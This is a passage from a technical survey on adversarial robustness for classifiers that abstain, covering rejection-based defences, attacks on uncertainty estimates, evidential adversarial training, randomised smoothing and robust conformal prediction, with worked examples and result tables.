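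Chen and colleagues applied this to images by adversarially training a network and running a short PGD search around each incoming image, rejecting the image if the search changed the predicted label. This approximates the detector in Tramèr's converse. They tested it with attacks designed to force rejections or to find wrong answers that the search would not change. They counted a rejection as a full error if the image had been changed by at most 5% of the attack radius. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the total robust loss was 0.43, compared with 0.50 for an adversarially trained network with a confidence threshold. At 16/255, twice the radius used in training, the losses were 0.78 and 0.85. Even with rejection, the attacker could still succeed on a large share of images.

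### Attackers who can submit anything

Many real attackers don't keep their changes small. Spammers, for example, cover explicit images with large coloured rectangles to get them past filters. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives guarantees for arbitrary test inputs. A fixed classifier with a fixed rejection rule cannot offer such guarantees, because an attacker who finds one accepted error can submit it thousands of times. The paper's method therefore examines the unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to reject, an approach known as transductive learning.

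The learner has $n$ labelled training examples and $n$ test inputs. The attacker sees the trained classifier and may replace any number of test inputs with anything. The correct label is a fixed function $f$ of the input, and $f$ belongs to a known class $C$. The VC dimension $d$ measures the flexibility of $C$. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in $C$ can label in every possible way.

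The algorithm, Rejectron, tolerates a share $\eta$ of errors:

1. Train a classifier $h$ from $C$ that gets every training example right.
2. Among all functions in $C$ that also get every training example right, find the one, $c$, that disagrees with $h$ on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
3. If they disagree on more than a share $\eta$ of the test set, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2.
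4. Otherwise stop, and use $h$ on the remaining inputs.

Suppose the training examples of class A lie between −1 and 1, those of class B lie between 9 and 11, and $C$ contains every rule that splits the line at one point. The classifier $h$ splits it at 5, but the true split is at 7. The attacker replaces 400 of 1,000 test inputs with the point 6, which $h$ wrongly labels B. A rule that splits at 8 fits the training data equally well and disagrees with $h$ on all 400. If $\eta$ is 1%, Rejectron rejects them. If the attacker had submitted only five such points, Rejectron might have accepted them, but the error rate would have been 0.5%.

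The accepted inputs that $h$ gets wrong can't make up more than a fraction $\eta$ of all test inputs, because $f$ is one of the functions that Rejectron compares with $h$. If they did, $f$ would disagree with $h$ on all of them and the algorithm would not have stopped.

Rejectron also rejects few genuine inputs. It never rejects a training example, and the genuine test inputs come from the same distribution. Each round rejects more than a share $\eta$ of the test set, so there are at most $1/\eta$ rounds, which limits how complicated the rejection region can become. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of genuine inputs it rejects is at most

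$$\frac1n\left(\frac{2d}{\eta}\log_2 2n+\log_2\frac1\delta\right).$$

Balancing the two rates makes each about $\sqrt{2d\log_2(2n)/n}$. For $d=10$, each rate is 5.9% with 100,000 training examples and as many test inputs, and 2.0% with a million of each. Ordinary learning error falls much faster, roughly as $d/n$, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes no method can improve on $\sqrt{d/n}$ in this setting. If even the best function in $C$ is wrong on 2% of inputs, in some cases no method can keep both rates below 5%.

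The guarantee does not limit how many inputs the system rejects. The system can reject every input the attacker changed or, after a natural shift, every input unlike the training data. If a new scanner's images never resemble the old ones, for example, it may reject them all.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on handwritten letters. This version trained a second classifier to distinguish training inputs from test inputs, and rejected those that were clearly test inputs. In one test, half the inputs were almost identical copies of a few letters that the original classifier got wrong. In the other, half were capitals, although the training data contained only lower-case letters. With a suitable threshold, the method had low error on both tests and rejected few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet handled the capitals well but failed on the copies of misclassified letters.

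The method has not carried over well to deep networks. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested a version on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255. The version's robust accuracy was 14.5%, and even that required a setting at which it rejected nothing. A modern network's VC dimension is usually larger than the number of training images, so the theoretical bound exceeds 100%.

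Palumbo and colleagues obtained a better result by designing for small changes. They adversarially trained a network on the training images and the unlabelled test images together, then rejected inputs close to its decision boundary. Robust accuracy was 73.9%, compared with 51.6% without rejection and 72.5% without the test images, so most of the benefit came from rejection. The attacker also had to target substitute networks, because the final network was trained after the attack. When the attacker could directly target an adversarially trained network with rejection, robust accuracy was 63.4%. In their theory, the number of training examples needed grows only linearly with the VC dimension, but the algorithm behind this result may fail to find any classifier that meets its conditions.

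### Attacks on a stream of inputs

Rejectron needs the whole test set at once. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced a setting in which inputs arrive one at a time, some from a fixed distribution and others from an attacker. The learner answers or abstains on each input, then sees the true label, but never finds out where the input came from. It is penalized for every wrong answer, but for abstaining only when the input came from the fixed distribution. Without the option to abstain, an attacker could force an unlimited number of mistakes even if $C$ contained only rules that split a line at one point.

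The newest results are in Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*. Their learner keeps the set $V$ of all functions in $C$ that fit the labels seen so far. If it knows the distribution of genuine inputs, it can measure its remaining uncertainty by

$$\Theta(V)=\sum_{k=0}^{d}\beta^k\rho_k(V),$$

where $\rho_k(V)$ is the probability that functions in $V$ can label $k$ new genuine inputs in every possible way, and $\beta$ is a number the designer chooses. For each input, the learner computes $\Theta$ separately for the functions that answer 0 and those that answer 1. If both values remain large, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer with the larger value.

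A wrong answer eliminates the functions with the larger value and shrinks $\Theta$ by a constant factor. Since $\Theta$ starts no higher than $(1+\beta)^d$ and never falls below 1, the number of mistakes is limited. Over $T$ rounds,

$$\text{mistakes}\le\frac{d\log(1+\beta)}{\log(4/3)},\qquad \text{expected abstentions on genuine inputs}\le\frac{2T}{\beta}.$$

With $d=10$ and $\beta=T=1{,}000{,}000$, the learner makes at most 480 mistakes and, on average, abstains on no more than two genuine inputs, however many inputs the attacker injects.

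The guarantee is much weaker if the learner doesn't know the distribution. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, against an attacker who fixes the injected inputs in advance, mistakes and wrongful abstentions can both be kept to the order of $\sqrt{dT}$, and that no learner can do substantially better on both for every class. Yu and Blanchard's earlier algorithm, in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026), had rates of about $T^{3/4}$. Ignoring constants and the dependence on $d$, that is about 32,000 in a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt T$. The new rates also hold, up to constants, when the learner never sees the labels of inputs it abstained on. Against attackers who adapt to the learner's decisions, similar rates are known only for classes with extra structure, such as linear classifiers, and the bounds are much larger.

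All these guarantees assume that the labels are correct. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) extends the original setting to labels with random errors.

### Why the results are compatible

The theorems answer different questions:

| | What the attacker can do | When a rejection costs something | What informs the rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
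| Tramèr | Change each input by at most $\varepsilon$ | When the input is clean | A fixed detector |
| Chen and colleagues | Change each input by at most $\varepsilon$ | When the input is clean or only slightly changed | A fixed classifier and its boundary |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Replace test inputs with anything | When the input is genuine | Training data and the whole unlabelled test set |
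| Blanchard and colleagues | Inject anything into a stream | When the input is genuine | Earlier inputs and their labels, and sometimes the genuine distribution |

Chen and colleagues' improvement is within the factor of two that Tramèr's theorem allows. Their classifier can avoid errors at a larger perturbation radius by rejecting inputs, and their loss function limits how many slightly perturbed inputs it may reject.

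Tramèr's reduction doesn't apply to Rejectron, whose rejection rule changes with the test set and whose guarantee doesn't involve distance. The two settings also define a correct answer differently. If an attacker replaces the point 0 with the point 10, Tramèr still counts A as the right answer, since the original input belonged to class A. Goldwasser and colleagues count B, the true label of the input the system received. If Tramèr's definition had no distance limit, a detector that accepts genuine inputs of both classes could not be robust.

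Rejectron's guarantee also permits some errors, as long as they make up a small share of the test set. The guarantee suits a filter that checks a day's images together and can tolerate a few mistakes. A car that must respond to each sign immediately has no complete test set to examine, and a single wrong prediction that it fails to reject could cause a crash.

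## Attacks on confidence estimates and training against them

A model that can abstain outputs a label and a confidence, and an attacker may want to change only the confidence. Suppose a hospital sends scans to specialists when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. If the model misreads a scan with low confidence and an attacker raises that confidence above the threshold, the specialist who would have caught the error never sees the scan. An attacker can also lower the confidence on scans the model reads correctly, which overloads specialists with unnecessary reviews. The model's diagnoses stay the same in both cases, so a hospital that monitors only accuracy would not notice.

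### Changing the confidence without changing the label

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, credit Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) with the first attack of this kind. Let $\hat y$ be the label that the model predicts for an input $x$, and $f_{\hat y}$ the probability it assigns to that label. The attack looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

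$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ s\,f_{\hat y}(x+\delta)\qquad\text{while } \hat y \text{ remains the most probable label,}$$

where $s=1$ if the prediction is wrong and $s=-1$ if it is right. Errors therefore gain confidence and correct predictions lose it. In the earlier example of ten predictions, moving the three errors to the top of the ranking would leave accuracy at 70% but raise selective risk at half coverage from 20% to 60%.

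This attacker has to know which predictions are wrong. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who doesn't know this and instead lowers the model's uncertainty on every input (an overconfidence attack) or raises it (an underconfidence attack). In one example, police use a tool that counts people in a crowd. The tool may undercount in bad light, but officers who see high uncertainty would know to disregard the number. An overconfidence attack removes that warning, and the attacker doesn't need to know the right count to do it.

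They implemented only the overconfidence attack. Their simplest version, the stabilising attack, raises the probability of the label that is already most probable. For an ensemble or a dropout network, it raises that label's average probability across all the sampled networks, which also makes them agree.

Lowering uncertainty without changing the answer is easier than attacking both label and uncertainty, as the attacks that defeated the detectors described earlier did. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 80% and a wrong answer 20%. An attacker who wants a confident wrong answer has to pass through 50/50, so the entropy rises from 0.72 bits to 1 before it falls. The stabilising attack can go straight to 99/1, which lowers the entropy to 0.08 bits. Ledda and colleagues found that attacks on uncertainty alone manipulated it more effectively than attacks that also tried to cause errors.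 In an undefended network, even a small change could make unfamiliar images score as less uncertain than every familiar one.

Distance-based scores are also vulnerable, because an attacker can lower the distance by moving an input's features towards the nearest class centre. An attack meant only to change the predicted label may have the same effect, because it moves the features towards the centre of a wrong class.

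### Why adversarial training lowers confidence

Obadinma and colleagues (2024) proposed a defence that trains networks on attacks against their calibration. The 2024 study by Ledda and colleagues asked whether a special defence is necessary, or whether ordinary adversarial training already protects uncertainty estimates. Adversarial training chooses the weights $\theta$ by solving

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\bigr)\Bigr].$$

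Adversarial training runs a short PGD attack on each training image to approximate the inner maximum, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked image. The usual loss depends only on the probability of the correct label and does not compare confidence across inputs. A network can therefore become harder to fool without getting better at assigning lower confidence to its errors than to its correct predictions.

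Training of this kind should also make a network less confident. Suppose there are two possible answers, and a fraction $z$ of scans with a certain appearance show disease. With enough data, ordinary training leads the network to predict disease with probability $z$. Now suppose an attacker can always lower the probability of the correct answer by $\beta$. If the network predicts $\alpha$ before the attack, its average loss afterwards is

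$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta)-(1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta),$$

which is lowest at

$$\alpha=z-\beta(2z-1).$$

With $z=0.9$ and $\beta=0.2$, the best prediction is 0.74. The network is now underconfident on clean scans, and its predictive entropy has risen from 0.47 bits to 0.83.

Ledda and colleagues argue from this that adversarial training protects against both kinds of attack. An overconfidence attack starts from a higher entropy, so it has to lower the entropy by more to reach any given low value. An underconfidence attack can reach the maximum entropy only at the boundary between the two answers, and a network with a robust label keeps its inputs away from that boundary.

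Neither argument is a guarantee. An attack that lowers confidence from 95% to 55% does not change the label but raises the entropy from 0.29 bits to 0.99, which is almost the maximum. A higher starting entropy also gives an overconfidence attack more room to lower it. The derivation holds $\beta$ fixed while the network changes, although $\beta$ depends on the network. The researchers acknowledge that their theory covers only two classes and assumes training reaches an equilibrium.

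### Tests on 23 robust networks

They tested 23 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public collection, 15 on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images and the other eight on 8,000 ImageNet images. For each image, they ran 150 steps of PGD to find the lowest entropy an attacker could reach, and another 150 to find the highest. They call the difference the uncertainty span.

On clean images, 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks and seven of the eight ImageNet networks were underconfident overall, by up to 39 percentage points, which agrees with the theory. The overconfidence attack made five of the CIFAR-10 networks and four of the ImageNet networks overconfident, the worst by 28 points. The other networks had started out so underconfident that after the attack they were still underconfident or roughly calibrated on average. The measure adds up signed errors, so overconfidence on some images can cancel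 underconfidence on others.

Robust accuracy predicted the uncertainty span poorly. One CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of only 52% but an average span of 0.34, among the narrowest. Another had a robust accuracy of 64% and the widest span, 0.92. The researchers report a slight correlation between the two measures, with some outliers. They mark the narrowest span of all as unreliable because that network's gradients are known to mislead attacks.

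An uncertainty score can have a narrow span and still be useless. A network that gave every input the same uncertainty would have a span of zero but couldn't rank the inputs. The span also changes when the network is recalibrated. Suppose an attacker can move the gap between two logits from 0.5 to 1.5, which raises the confidence from 62% to 82% and gives an entropy span of 0.27 bits. If an engineer corrects underconfidence by setting the softmax temperature to 0.5, the same attack raises the confidence from 73% to 95%, and the span grows to 0.56 bits. This correction doesn't change the order of the inputs or the attacker's ability to rearrange it.

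A test with unfamiliar images comes closer to measuring what a threshold would do. Ledda and colleagues mixed the CIFAR-10 images with 800 pictures of similar but unfamiliar things, and attacked the unfamiliar ones to lower their entropy. They measured the AUROC, the probability that an unfamiliar image scores as more uncertain than a familiar one, so 50% is chance. The attack lowered it from about 82% to between 64% and 68% for five of the six networks they tested. For the sixth it fell from 84% to 35%, which means the attacked pictures usually scored as less uncertain than the CIFAR-10 images.

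The researchers conclude that adversarial training prevents the complete failure they had found in undefended networks, but the sixth network is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The experiments also can't show how much of the remaining protection came from adversarial training, because all 23 networks received it.

### Robust accuracy and uncertainty ranking

In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) measured ranking directly, using a benchmark that holds almost everything except the training method constant. They trained two network architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. They used four ways of augmenting the training images, such as masking out a square, and trained each setup with three random seeds. They tested every network on clean images, images with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, and attacked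 images. The main attack was AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks that needs no tuning, usually with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel.

The benchmark compares six existing methods. Standard adversarial training uses the objective above. TRADES trains on the labels of clean images and adds a penalty when an attack changes the prediction. IKL-AT does the same with a modified measure of the change, and TRADES-EMFF adds evidential outputs to TRADES. The other two add weight perturbation, one to standard adversarial training and one to TRADES. At each step, weight perturbation shifts the network's weights in the direction that raises the loss, so that training favours solutions that tolerate small changes in the weights.

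These results are for the larger network on CIFAR-10, averaged over clean and attacked images and over the four kinds of augmentation. AUGRC, the measure of accepted errors introduced earlier, is in hundredths here, and lower is better. The last column, averaged from figures in the supplement, gives the probability that a wrong prediction scores as more uncertain than a right one.

| Training method | Accuracy | AUGRC | AUROC |
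|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 68.05% | 7.85 | 90.9% |
| Standard, with weight perturbation | 68.07% | 8.02 | 89.2% |
| TRADES | 68.53% | 8.49 | 86.7% |
| TRADES-EMFF | 68.56% | 8.51 | 86.9% |
| IKL-AT | 69.90% | 8.00 | 85.2% |
| TRADES, with weight perturbation | 70.29% | 7.68 | 86.5% |
| Evidential adversarial training | 71.84% | 6.52 | 90.3% |

IKL-AT was more accurate than standard adversarial training but had a worse AUGRC. Because AUGRC improves with both accuracy and ranking, IKL-AT must have been worse at ranking its errors, and the AUROC column confirms this. Of the six existing methods, the oldest and simplest ranked its errors best.

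In the supplement's results, IKL-AT had a worse AUGRC than standard adversarial training on clean images (4.2 compared with 3.2) and on corrupted images (7.0 compared with 5.9). Its AUGRC was better on attacked images (11.8 compared with 12.5) because it classified four percentage points more of them correctly, which outweighed its worse ranking. An engineer who chose IKL-AT for its robust accuracy would therefore get a less useful abstention rule on ordinary and degraded images, which most systems receive far more often than attacked ones.

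Sournac and colleagues also measured what share of attacked images a network could answer while getting at most 5% of its answers wrong. With one kind of augmentation, the share was 26% for TRADES with weight perturbation, 23% for IKL-AT and 18% for TRADES-EMFF. With an ideal selector, the same networks would have answered between 53% and 58%, so their confidence rankings excluded more than half of the correct predictions.

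All three networks had an AUROC above 90% on the attacked images, so the researchers overstate the result when they say that uncertainty no longer separates right predictions from wrong ones. But about half of the predictions were wrong, and when errors are this common, even a small share of them among the most confident predictions is enough to reach a 5% error limit.

### Evidential adversarial training

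To improve the ranking, Sournac and colleagues combined adversarial training with an evidential network, which outputs an amount $\alpha_k$ for each answer and predicts the probabilities $\alpha_k/S$, where $S$ is the total. Their method has a loss with two parts. The first part, the evidence loss, uses only the clean image. It rewards evidence for the correct answer and penalises evidence for the others:

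$$L_{\text{clean}}=-\log\frac{\alpha_y}{S}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl[\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\bigr].$$

Here $\tilde\alpha$ is the output with the evidence for the correct answer removed, so the penalty is zero if the network outputs no evidence for any wrong answer.

The second part compares the clean image with an attacked version. The attack used in training searches for the permitted change that moves the logarithms of the evidence values furthest, and training then pulls them back together. The full objective is

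$$L_{\text{clean}}+w\,D\bigl(\log\alpha,\ \log\alpha'\bigr),$$

where $\alpha'$ is the output for the attacked image, $D$ is the measure of difference from IKL-AT, and $w=20$ in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

The logarithms matter because applying the softmax function to $\log\alpha$ gives the predicted probabilities $\alpha_k/S$. If no $\log\alpha_k$ moves by more than $\rho$, then each $\alpha_k$ and the total $S$ change by a factor of at most $e^{\rho}$, so each probability changes by a factor of at most $e^{2\rho}$. With $\rho=0.1$, a probability of 60% stays between 49% and 73%.

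A limit on this movement also makes successful attacks easier to notice. Suppose the network chooses between two answers and gets a clean image right. With $\rho=0.1$, an attack can change the gap between the two logarithms by at most 0.2, so if it changes the label, the wrong answer leads by no more than 0.2, which is a confidence of 55%. A threshold well above 55% would catch every such error. But the researchers don't show that $\rho$ is this small for any trained network, and the limit doesn't prevent confident errors on clean images.

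On the larger CIFAR-10 network, the new method had an average accuracy of 71.84% and an AUGRC of 6.52, compared with 70.29% and 7.68 for TRADES with weight perturbation, the best existing method. Most of the gain in accuracy came from clean images, where the new method scored 87.8% and TRADES with weight perturbation 85.5%. Under AutoAttack, the new method scored 55.9%, IKL-AT 55.8% and TRADES with weight perturbation 55.1%.

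Its AUROC was slightly below that of standard adversarial training, the simplest method. The new method therefore seems to avoid the damage that other strong methods do to the ranking while being more accurate than all of them, which is a useful combination.

Across the two datasets, two architectures and four kinds of augmentation, evidential adversarial training had the lowest average AUGRC in 13 of 16 comparisons. Standard adversarial training beat it twice with the smaller network on CIFAR-10, and IKL-AT beat it once with the larger network on CIFAR-100. Evidential adversarial training also had the lowest AUGRC on corrupted images with all four kinds of augmentation on the larger CIFAR-10 network. It took about a third less time to train than TRADES with weight perturbation.

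### Where the improvement comes from

The new method also uses weight perturbation, so its comparison with standard adversarial training doesn't isolate the evidential part. Sournac and colleagues removed or replaced one component at a time, using the larger CIFAR-10 network and one kind of augmentation:

| Version | Accuracy | AUGRC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 71.51% | 6.67 | 89.8% |
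| Without weight perturbation | 68.46% | 8.21 | 89.5% |
| Ordinary log loss on clean images | 69.56% | 7.88 | 86.5% |
| Without alignment | 20.11% | 37.67 | 79.0% |
| Ordinary attack during training | 71.26% | 6.38 | 92.6% |
| For comparison: standard adversarial training | 67.78% | 7.93 | 90.5% |

Without weight perturbation, the method's AUGRC is worse than that of standard adversarial training, so the headline result depends on the perturbation. But weight perturbation can't explain the result alone, because adding it to standard adversarial training with this augmentation made AUGRC worse (8.41). In the new method, it mainly raised accuracy under attack, from 50% to 56%, and barely changed the AUROC.

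The evidence loss improved the ranking more. Replacing it with the ordinary log loss lowered the AUROC by more than three percentage points. However, it isn't entirely clear which evidence loss the researchers used. Their formula is the log loss of the mean prediction plus a penalty, but their training settings list the average log loss over the Dirichlet distribution. These two losses treat the amount of evidence differently, as an earlier section explained.

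The network without alignment classified only 39% of clean images correctly, whereas an undefended network normally gets over 90% on CIFAR-10. Its training seems to have gone wrong, so it is hard to tell from this result how much alignment adds to a working network.

Training with an ordinary attack on the label, rather than the special attack on the evidence, improved AUGRC from 6.67 to 6.38 and lowered accuracy by only a quarter of a point. The table gives no spread across training runs, so the small differences may be noise, but the results don't support the idea that training has to target the evidence directly.

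Another part of the advantage may come from the choice of uncertainty score. The paper defines the score as the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which doesn't depend on the total evidence $S$. But in the supplement, which reports entropy-based results for every method, only the new method's figures differ from the main results. The main results therefore seem to use a different score for the new method. In a test with 100 steps of PGD and one kind of augmentation, the new method had an AUGRC of 12.77 on attacked images with its own score and 13.14 with entropy, compared with 13.41 for TRADES with weight perturbation. With entropy, the new method still came first, but by less than half the original margin.

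### The missing test

Sournac and colleagues trained their method against attacks on the evidence but tested it with AutoAttack and with PGD at 20 and 100 steps, which try to cause wrong labels. They didn't test it against any attack aimed at uncertainty.

AutoAttack is a particularly lenient test of an uncertainty score. With standard adversarial training, the AUROC for detecting errors was 97% under AutoAttack and 85% on clean images. This is probably because AutoAttack's standard software keeps the original image whenever it fails to change the label. The correct predictions are then all on clean images and keep their usual confidence, while the errors tend to lie near the boundary between two labels. PGD, by contrast, changes every image, including those the network still classifies correctly.

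The results for the new method with one kind of augmentation show how much this matters:

| Attack | Accuracy on attacked images | AUGRC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 56.5% | 10.42 | 96.1% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 60.5% | 12.77 | 79.3% |

PGD caused fewer errors but damaged the ranking far more, even though it wasn't designed to. An attack designed to damage the ranking, like the PGD+ attack on Bayesian networks described earlier, might do much more. Galil and El-Yaniv's attack would be a good test because it leaves the labels unchanged, so any rise in AUGRC would come from the ranking. The overconfidence attack would test whether a network's errors can pass a fixed threshold, and the underconfidence attack would show how many extra cases an attacker could send to reviewers.

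## Guarantees under attack: randomised smoothing and conformal prediction

A certificate holds against every permitted change, but methods that trace ranges of values through a network's layers, like the certification of Bayesian networks described earlier, scale poorly to large networks. Randomised smoothing needs only the network's outputs. It runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and derives a guarantee from how often the network gives each answer.

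### Randomised smoothing

Take any classifier $f$ and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of an image. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the answer that $f$ gives most often on such noisy copies:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\bigl[f(x+\eta)=c\bigr],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common answer and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that $g$ gives the same answer for every input whose Euclidean (L2) distance from $x$ is less than

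$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Since $p_B$ is at most $1-p_A$, the radius is at least $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With noise of 0.5 and a top-class probability of at least 0.9, that is $0.5\times1.28=0.64$.

The proof relies on overlap. If an attacker moves an image by a distance that is small compared with $\sigma$, most noisy copies of the new image could equally well have come from the old one, so the vote can't change much. For a given $p_A$, the most fragile classifier is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. An attack of size $r$ lowers its top share to

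$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma\bigr).$$

In the example, an attack of size 0.3 can lower the share from 90% to 75% at worst, and one of size 0.64 can lower it to 50%. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the method classifies $n$ noisy copies of the input and replaces $p_A$ with a lower confidence bound, which in the experiments had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. This is an ordinary statistical bound on a proportion, like the one Geifman and El-Yaniv used to set a threshold for abstention. Here it gives a worst-case guarantee, because if the bound is right, no change an attacker makes within the radius can alter the answer. The 0.1% covers only error from randomly sampling the noise.

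Large radii need many samples. Even if every copy gets the same answer, 100 copies with $\sigma=0.5$ certify a radius of only 0.75, and 100,000 copies certify 1.9. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies and needed 110 seconds per image. They chose the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius | Correct and certified | Correct without attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
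| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise makes larger radii possible but hides details that the classifier needs, so ordinary accuracy falls. The classifier also has to train on noisy images, or it may not recognise them.

Answering without certifying a radius takes much less computation. The system classifies perhaps 100 copies and abstains if the votes for the two leading answers are too close. Classifying 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. At the lowest noise level in the table, the system abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000, so most of the abstentions with 100 copies came from having too few samples. An attacker can still cause abstentions with a change slightly smaller than $R$, by pushing the vote close to a tie.

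The same formula limits attacks on confidence. Suppose the smoothed classifier misclassifies a scan with a vote share of 60%, and an attacker wants to push that share past a threshold of 80%. With $\sigma=0.5$, a change of size 0.25 can raise it to 77% at most. The threshold would still catch this error, provided that the system uses enough copies to estimate the share accurately. None of the uncertainty scores in the previous section came with such a limit.

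### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a different kind of guarantee. It outputs a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and in this section "coverage" means the share of sets that do so. The split version works with any trained classifier. For 90% coverage with 99 labelled calibration examples that the classifier did not train on, the steps are:

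1. Give each calibration example a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigns to its true label.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold $q$. In general, with $n$ examples and an error rate of $\alpha$, the rank is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
3. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label, and put a label in the set if its score is at most $q$.

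The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 examples is equally likely. The score of the new input's true label is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is among the lowest 90 with probability 90%, and in that case the set contains the label. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is badly calibrated or useless, but the sets will be larger.

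Suppose $q=0.85$, so a label needs a probability of at least 15% to be included in the prediction set. If the model assigns probabilities of 74%, 16% and 10% to three diagnoses for a scan, the set contains the first two. A natural rule is to act on the prediction when the set has one label and send all other scans to a specialist.

The 90% is an average over both inputs and possible calibration samples. With 99 calibration examples, the long-run coverage of one hospital's threshold varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to sets of a given size. If 80 scans in 100 get a single label and 20 get every label, the 20 large sets always contain the true label. With overall coverage of 90%, all 10 misses are therefore among the 80 single labels, an error rate of 12.5%. To limit errors among the answers it gives, a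 system has to control that rate directly, as Geifman and El-Yaniv's method and risk-controlled answering by language models do.

### Two ways to attack a prediction set

An attacker who changes test inputs but not the calibration data breaks exchangeability. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, distinguishes attacks that make the set miss the true label from attacks that keep the true label but greatly enlarge the set. If the second diagnosis in the example is correct, lowering its probability from 16% to 12% removes it from the set and leaves a single wrong diagnosis that no specialist will check. Raising the third diagnosis's probability from 10% to 15% instead gives a set of all three, which includes the correct diagnosis but is useless. These two attacks correspond to the overconfidence and underconfidence attacks described earlier.

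The same attack can lower coverage or enlarge the prediction sets, depending on whether the calibration data are attacked too. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* calibrated on clean CIFAR-10 images and attacked only the test images, and coverage fell below its target. *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) attacked both the calibration and test images. Exchangeability then held and coverage stayed good, but the sets of undefended networks grew to include nearly every label. On clean images, the same networks' sets had averaged 1.03 of the 10 labels on CIFAR-10 and 2.39 of the 100 on CIFAR-100.

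### Widening the threshold

A prediction set can keep its coverage under attack if the defender knows a limit on how much the attack can raise a label's score. Suppose no input change of size $\varepsilon$ or less can raise any label's score by more than $M$. If the true label's score on the clean input was at most $q$, its score on the attacked input is at most $q+M$. A set that includes every label scoring up to $q+M$ therefore has at least 90% coverage under any such attack.

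With $M=0.05$, a diagnosis needs a probability of only 10% to enter the set. The correct diagnosis, which the attacker had lowered to 12%, stays in. But the defence also enlarges the set for the clean scan, which now includes the third diagnosis. The practical value of a robust method depends on how small it can make $M$.

*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) describes two ways to correct for an attack. A system can bound what the clean score might have been for each test input it receives, or bound how an attack could affect each calibration example. Correcting the calibration examples lets the defender do the work before deployment.

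### Smoothing, verification and Lipschitz bounds

Gendler and colleagues (2022) found $M$ with randomised smoothing. They averaged each label's score over noisy copies of the input and applied $\Phi^{-1}$ to the average. The result can change by at most $\varepsilon/\sigma$, so they added that amount to the threshold. With $\varepsilon=0.25$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the threshold rises by 0.5 on the transformed scale, so a label that needed an average probability of 15% to enter the prediction set now needs only 6%.

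Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, pointed out that this proof needs the exact average, whereas the software uses a finite sample. Their correction treats the sample average as the score and allows for an error of

$$b=\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\beta}{2N}}$$

when moving between the sample average and the true one, where $N$ is the number of copies and $\beta$ the permitted chance of a larger error. The correction enters twice, once for the clean input and once for the attacked one. With $N=1{,}000$ and $\beta=0.001$, $b$ is 0.059, and the cut-off in the example rises above 1. No score can exceed 1, so every label enters every set. With 10,000 copies, a label needs an average probability of about 3%.

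Yan and colleagues also found that the corrected method often returned the full list of labels in their experiments. They reduced this problem by reshaping the scores so that fewer lie just above the threshold, and by training the network to produce smaller sets. These changes made the sets up to 4.4 times smaller on CIFAR-10 and up to 16.9 times smaller on ImageNet. A 16.9-fold reduction would cut a set of all 1,000 ImageNet labels to about 59.

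Verification-based methods, such as the one in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), use a solver to bound each score over all permitted changes. They need no noise and no correction for sampling. But exact bounds are usually infeasible to compute, and approximate bounds become looser and take more computation as networks grow.

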